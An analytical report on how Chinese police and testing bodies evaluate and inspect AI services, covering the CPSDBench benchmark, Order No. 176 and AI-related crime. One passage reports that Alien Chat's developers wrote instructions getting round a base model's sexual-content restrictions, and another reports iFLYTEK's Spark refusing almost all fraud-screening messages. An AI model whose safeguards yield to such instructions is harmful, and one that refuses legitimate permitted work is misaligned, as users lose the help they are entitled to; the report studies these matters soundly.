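| Writing case reports | 100 | GPT-3.5 | 0.805 | 0.754 |
| Analysing cases and the law | 50 | ERNIE Bot | 0.763 | 0.689 |

The scores use different measures, so a 0.76 for a summary can't be compared directly with a 0.86 for spotting fraud. For the four classification tasks and the knowledge test, the score is the share of correct answers. For the three tasks on finding details or relationships, the score falls when a model misses an item or invents one. For the three writing tasks, the score measures how close the model's text is in meaning to a reference answer.

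An exact comparison would mark "around 9:00 am" wrong if the expected answer was "9:00 am". Tong and colleagues therefore combined an exact-match score with a near-match score: *total = α × exact + (1 − α) × near*, where α is the weight of the exact score. In fraud cases, however, they required names and sums of money to match exactly.

GPT-4 was best at classifying and extracting information, while Chinese models did better on police knowledge and legal analysis. All the models were poor at working out relationships in drug cases, such as who had sold drugs to whom. Many also too often labelled ordinary messages as fraudulent, which could waste officers' time or cast suspicion on innocent people. These models are now well out of date, so the scores are little help in choosing a system today.

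CPSDBench measures how useful a model is for police work, not how safe it is for the public. The clearest example is iFLYTEK's Spark, which scored 0.0025 on fraud detection, or one correct answer in 400, because its safety filter blocked almost all the messages. A police officer sorting suspicious messages needs the model to read them, so the benchmark counts a refusal as a failure. A safety test for a public chatbot rewards refusals of dangerous requests, and would also cover matters that CPSDBench leaves out, such as whether the model helps a user write a scam.

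The evidence that the institute has since tested models is indirect. Bo Jin, who co-wrote the benchmark, also listed an affiliation with the national engineering research centre that later co-wrote the 2026 white paper. This suggests a continuing interest in how to test AI under MLPS, but does not show that the institute has tested any particular AI service for safety.

The institute's role in certifying security products is also unclear from the rules. The national certification authority's *网络关键设备和网络安全专用产品安全认证实施规则* (2023) require a laboratory test of a sample product and supervision after certification, but they do not name the institute.

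### Other testing bodies

MIIT's research bodies have a clearer record of testing models for safety. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 review of Chinese institutions that do work similar to that of the British and American AI safety institutes, recommends the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) as a partner on model evaluations. CAICT's Fangsheng platform tests answers for gender bias, violent content and breaches of "public order and morality". It also tests for "anti-human inclinations" and for models that demand rights, which may reflect concern about losing control of AI. The review lists no police institute among the potential counterparts.

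The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center is also building a safety benchmark. Zhu Yumeng's *大模型安全测评基准共建行动正式启动* (2026) lists six areas, including harmful content, privacy, fairness and resistance to errors or attacks. In July the centre was still looking for partners, so the benchmark was only a plan.

The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center has a broad mandate to test products and systems and look for vulnerabilities, but its new AI qualification rates companies that sell AI security services, not AI models. According to the centre's *信息安全服务资质申请与维持指南* (2026), a company applying for the lowest level needs at least four certified security specialists and pays RMB 36,000. The centre's 2025 list had eight types of qualification, none of them for AI.

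In Shanghai, the institute and the city's testing centre do some of the same work. The city's industry regulator, 上海市经济信息化委 (2023), listed both as support bodies for network and data security, covering on-site checks, risk assessment and emergency support. It also listed CAICT for on-site checks and risk assessment.

The Shanghai centre has since moved further into AI. On 14 September 2026 it launched a public testing platform for generative AI, with guidance from the city's internet and industry regulators. The platform tests models for illegal content, bias and factual errors, checks the labels on AI-generated files, detects deepfakes and looks for security flaws in code. The launch announcement (2026) puts the platform's accuracy in identifying unacceptable answers at 95% or more, but does not explain how the centre measured this. A small company in Shanghai can therefore use the centre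 to test its chatbot's answers, while an MLPS assessment from the institute would cover the servers the chatbot runs on.

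## Police inspections of AI services and AI-related crime

The police have two separate powers over AI companies and their users. They can inspect a company to check whether it meets its security duties, even if they suspect nobody of a crime. After an inspection, the police themselves decide what to do next, such as whether to issue a warning. When they do suspect a crime, they can open a criminal case, question people, search premises and seize computers. The case then goes to prosecutors and a court.

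Minor offences against public order fall between the two. The police can detain someone for up to 15 days without trial for such an offence, including spreading rumours online.

The ministry wants its officers to connect inspections with the fight against crime. On 6 December 2026 its Cybersecurity Bureau published a notice that presents inspections as a way to prevent and deal with cybercrime (reported in National Business Daily, *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护*, 2026). This is reasonable because a weak login system that breaches a security duty may also let criminals in. However, because of the limit in Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law, officers should not use an inspection to collect evidence for a criminal case they have not opened.

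### Order No. 176

The ministry issued new inspection measures as Order No. 176 on 7 August 2026, and they took effect on 1 October. They revise its *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies* (2018). In a summary published in Xinhua's *公安部发布《公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法》* (2026), the ministry said the old rules needed updating because China had since passed the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

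Under new measures, the police can inspect network operators and anyone who processes data or personal information. USITO, an American technology trade association, also lists operators of critical information infrastructure and suppliers of network products and services in its note *MPS Released Measures for Cyberspace Security Supervision and Inspection* (2026). According to MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026), the measures bring algorithms more explicitly under police inspection. A company with a public chatbot would fit several of these categories because it runs a network, stores conversations and usually holds its users' phone numbers.

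The consultation on the draft closed on 28 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Public Security closes consultation on draft Measures*. The draft defined cyberspace security as network, data and information security. In Chinese regulation, information security usually includes the content a service publishes. An inspection can therefore cover a chatbot's answers, which the general MLPS test items do not cover.

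The draft described the following checks.

| Check | What the police do | Who may do it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online patrol | Look through online information and scan for vulnerabilities | The police; higher-level forces can organise patrols across their area | The method must not endanger security; officers follow up any risk offline |
| Content moderation test | Test how well a service screens information | As for online patrols | The police tell the company the time and scope in advance |
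| Remote vulnerability probe or penetration test | Look for ways into a system, or try to break in | Police at prefecture level or above | Advance notice; no disruption; not for critical information infrastructure |
| On-site inspection | Visit the operator | County-level police or above, where the operator is based | For an individual, police where the person usually lives may do it |

Under the final measures, as in the earlier version, only police at the level of a prefecture-level city or above may order remote tests. That level ranks between a province and a county, so a county police force cannot decide by itself to try to break into a company's system. The restriction is sensible because a careless penetration test can crash a service or expose the data it is meant to protect.

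The content moderation test could be especially useful for inspecting AI services. Officers could send a chatbot questions it should refuse and count how many it answers. The generative AI standard GB/T 45654 already has question banks and pass marks for this kind of test, but it is unclear whether the police use them.

Before an on-site inspection in a particular industry, the police must notify the CAC and the industry's regulator, and they should inspect jointly where possible. Under the measures, the police should also avoid repeated inspections and are encouraged to use online checks, which disrupt businesses less. The notice requirement does not give the CAC a right to refuse an inspection. The police and the CAC could still visit a company separately if they fail to agree on a joint inspection.

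Depending on what they find, the police can press the company to correct a problem, send it an official advisory letter or punish it. Officers must protect any trade secrets and personal information they come across, which could include a model's training data or users' conversations. The measures make officers liable for neglecting their duties, abusing their powers or leaking state secrets.

### Outside help and the institute

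The police may commission an outside organisation, called a technical support body, to help with an inspection. The 2018 rules already allowed them to hire cybersecurity firms with suitable technical skills and required those firms to maintain confidentiality. Order No. 176 also sets security requirements for such work. This help could be important for AI inspections, because few local police forces are likely to have specialists who can examine a large language model.

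No public source shows the police commissioning the Third Research Institute to inspect an AI service, although it would be an obvious choice. The December notice credits local cyber police, organised by the Cybersecurity Bureau, and names no outside body. The institute's contract in Qingpu was for MLPS assessments, and Shanghai listed it as a support body for on-site checks by the city's industry regulator, not the police.

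### The inspection figures

The police were inspecting AI services well before Order No. 176 took effect. Jiang Guoli of the Criminal Investigation Bureau said at the July 2026 press conference that they had carried out more than 600 inspections in the first half of the year. They had taken enforcement action against providers more than 30 times, including warnings, orders to correct problems and shutdowns, according to He. The 2018 rules were still in force then, so these figures are not evidence of the order's effect.

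China Central Television's *公安机关采取多种措施打击整治“利用新技术实施犯罪”* (2026) gives the same figures, but it covers the same press conference and does not confirm them independently.

If all the enforcement actions followed from inspections, about one inspection in 20 led to enforcement. This could mean that most companies obeyed the rules, that the inspections were superficial, or that officers settled most problems informally. Jiang said the police also monitor large models for security risks and tell operators to remove the risks, so a company may fix a fault without appearing in the enforcement figures. The total also counts a warning and a shutdown as one action each, although a shutdown could put a small company out of business.

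It is also unclear how much of the industry the police inspected. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed AI filing for 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the CAC. Even if each of the 600 inspections covered a different service on these lists, the police would have checked only just over a quarter of the 2,200 listed. They may have inspected some services twice, or some that were on neither list.

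### The notice of 6 December 2026

During 2026 the Cybersecurity Bureau had local police inspect AI models and services that had completed AI filing or registration. According to the December notice, the police found weaknesses in information, network and data security. Most operators had put their effort into making the model "say fewer wrong things" and could not show that they controlled what happened to its output and data.

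This is a plausible result of how China regulates AI. The question banks and pass marks give companies a clear target for a model's answers, and a company that fails them may have trouble launching its service. Poor records of where data came from or who used it are much less visible until a leak happens or an inspector asks for them. The notice does not include the number of services with each weakness, so readers cannot tell from it how common the worst problems were.

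The bureau also complained of companies that bought security equipment and never used it, or wrote rules and never carried them out. It warned that if a company cannot prove it carried out one of its own rules, inspectors may treat the rule as evidence of poor management. For example, a chatbot company with a written policy of deleting conversations after 90 days would also need deletion records, or inspectors could count the policy against it.

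The notice recommends that companies:

- detect and block high-risk requests, and check the purpose of sensitive ones
- label output and control outside data sources according to their risk
- fix ordinary software flaws as well as those specific to AI, and check for both before launch
- keep records that show where data came from and how they used it

Companies can learn from these recommendations what the police are likely to ask for under Order No. 176, although the recommendations are not new law. The last one would also make crimes easier to investigate.

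### Applications built on a filed model

The bureau says that a company offering the public an application built on someone else's model is itself a service provider, even if that model has completed AI filing. The company must register the application and complete a security assessment itself. The bureau describes filing as an entry procedure, not proof of security.

The CAC intends a similar but lighter procedure for these applications. A provider that directly calls a filed model, for example through an API (a connection between two programs), registers with the local CAC office instead of repeating the base model's full AI filing. It must also display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

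Many companies may not realise this. Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi of the law firm Jincheng Tongda write in *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026) that companies often give too little thought to whether they can launch a service as soon as they have connected it to a model. They describe businesses adding generative AI to customer service, marketing, training and office work.

The police have a good argument for assessing applications separately, because an application can change how a model behaves. Its developer may write new instructions, connect a customer database or let the model search the web. The base model's provider tested the model without these additions. But small companies could find a separate assessment expensive, and might reasonably ask to reuse the base model's test results for anything they have not changed.

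The developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, wrote instructions that got round the underlying model's restrictions on sexual content. In September 2025, Shanghai's Xuhui District People's Court convicted two of them under the Criminal Law of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. A higher court heard their appeal in January 2026. An inspection under the AI rules might have ended with an order to correct the app or shut it down, rather than prison sentences.

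### Fraud, intrusion and rumours

Jiang described three main kinds of AI-related crime. Some offenders forge identities to enter government or company systems and steal data or money. Others impersonate an acquaintance or an authority figure to deceive a victim. Still others use AI to generate rumours. He said the police also pursue the groups that supply these offenders with technology.

The police try to stop fraud early with models that look for suspicious patterns, such as frequent video calls from strangers, silent calls that may record a person's voice, repeated requests for images of faces, and video requests from abroad. The system warns local officers, who try to reach likely victims before they transfer any money. The national anti-fraud app also lets people upload a suspicious video, recording or picture to check for signs of AI generation. The reports of the press conference give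 no error rates for either tool.

In the first half of 2026, the police handled more than 170 cases of rumours made with AI and dealt with more than 190 people. The Chinese term for "dealt with" can cover anything from a minor penalty to a criminal case, so the second figure is not a count of convictions. The figures do not show how many rumours concerned disasters, companies or politics, or whether the number had risen since 2025. Although Jiang put intrusion and fraud before rumours, the reports contain no figures for AI-related cases of either.

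In an early rumour case in April 2023, police in Pingliang, Gansu province, found an article claiming that a train had hit road workers and killed nine people. No such accident had happened. More than 20 accounts had posted versions of the story, which had drawn over 15,000 clicks. The police traced them to a man surnamed Hong, who had used ChatGPT to rewrite old news stories and earn money from the traffic.

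The police placed Hong under criminal restrictions on suspicion of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a public order offence that normally carries up to five years in prison. They announced the case in May 2023, before any trial, so the announcement does not show what penalty, if any, Hong received. The deep synthesis provisions had taken effect that January, but the police relied on the older Criminal Law for the suspected offence.

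### The draft cybercrime law

The ministry is seeking a stronger position in this field through a new law on preventing and controlling cybercrime, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026), which it published as a draft for comment in January 2026. Article 4 puts the ministry in charge of this work and requires other departments, including the CAC and the telecoms authority, to cooperate closely with it. Under the Cybersecurity Law, by contrast, the CAC coordinates and the police are one of several agencies. The 2022 law against telecoms and online fraud already gives the ministry the lead on fraud, and the draft would extend that role to cybercrime in general.

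Article 2 would also hold foreign organisations and individuals liable if they serve users in mainland China, break the law and harm China's security, the public interest or people's rights. This could cover an AI company abroad, although Chinese police would struggle to enforce a penalty against one with no staff or assets in China.

Article 5 requires telecoms, financial and internet companies to follow the mandatory parts of national standards. It would not make a recommended standard such as GB/T 45654 binding, but the mandatory standards that TC260 is writing for AI agents and human-like services could be relevant. The institute might gain influence if it helped write a mandatory standard, but Article 4 gives duties to government departments and no role to the institute.

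In July 2026 Jiang still listed the law among legislation that the police were trying to advance. There is no sign that the legislature has adopted it.

### The planned AI security review

The AI security review that Jiang mentioned, which is meant to stop criminals from misusing AI services, is at an earlier stage. There is no published draft, and it is unclear which services the review would cover, whether it would take place before they launch, or who would carry it out.

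Providers can often do the existing security assessment themselves, whereas in China's cybersecurity review, which the CAC leads, officials examine a company's purchase or activity and can block it. If the ministry intends a similar review for AI, the police could gain a say before a service reaches the public. The CAC would have reason to object, because it already controls AI filing.

Reviewers would need technical help to judge whether criminals could misuse a model. The institute might be chosen to provide it because it has some relevant experience from CPSDBench, but there is no evidence that the ministry has involved it in planning the review.

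### The dispute over rumour policing

The ministry's case for policing AI is strongest on fraud, impersonation and intrusion. Criminals can use a cloned voice to trick parents into sending money, or a forged face to get into a company's system. Victims can show what they lost, and a court can examine the payments and computer records. Few people would object to the police pursuing such crimes, although some might object to how much data the warning models need.

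Rumours are harder to judge because the police have to decide whether a statement is false and whether it disturbed public order. The Gansu story was an easy case because its claim that a train had killed nine workers was false and its author wanted advertising money. But the same powers cover claims about protests, officials or disease, which the government may have its own reasons to suppress. Chinese lawyers call "picking quarrels" a "pocket crime" because it is vague enough to cover almost anything, and Human Rights Watch has long criticised its use against activists and government critics.

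The police have made serious mistakes with this power. In January 2020, officers in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading false information after he warned colleagues about a new illness. He later died of Covid-19. That March, a national investigation found the reprimand improper, and the Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised. Li had not used AI, but a doctor who wrote the same warning with a chatbot today could face the same accusation.

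China's content rules, from the internet measures of the 1990s to GB/T 45654, group false information with subversion. A cautious AI company may therefore block true but unwelcome claims along with false ones. Automated detection would make mistakes too, because no model can reliably identify a true report that officials have not yet confirmed.

This does not prove that the 170 cases were mainly political. Many may have resembled the one in Gansu, and false reports of disasters can cause panic or send rescuers to the wrong place. But the danger from fraud does not justify a rumour case, which needs its own evidence of falsehood and harm. The Cybersecurity Bureau publishes examples that it selects itself, including ten rumour cases in June 2026. A full list with the disputed statements, the resulting harm and the penalties would let outsiders judge how often the police punished political speech.
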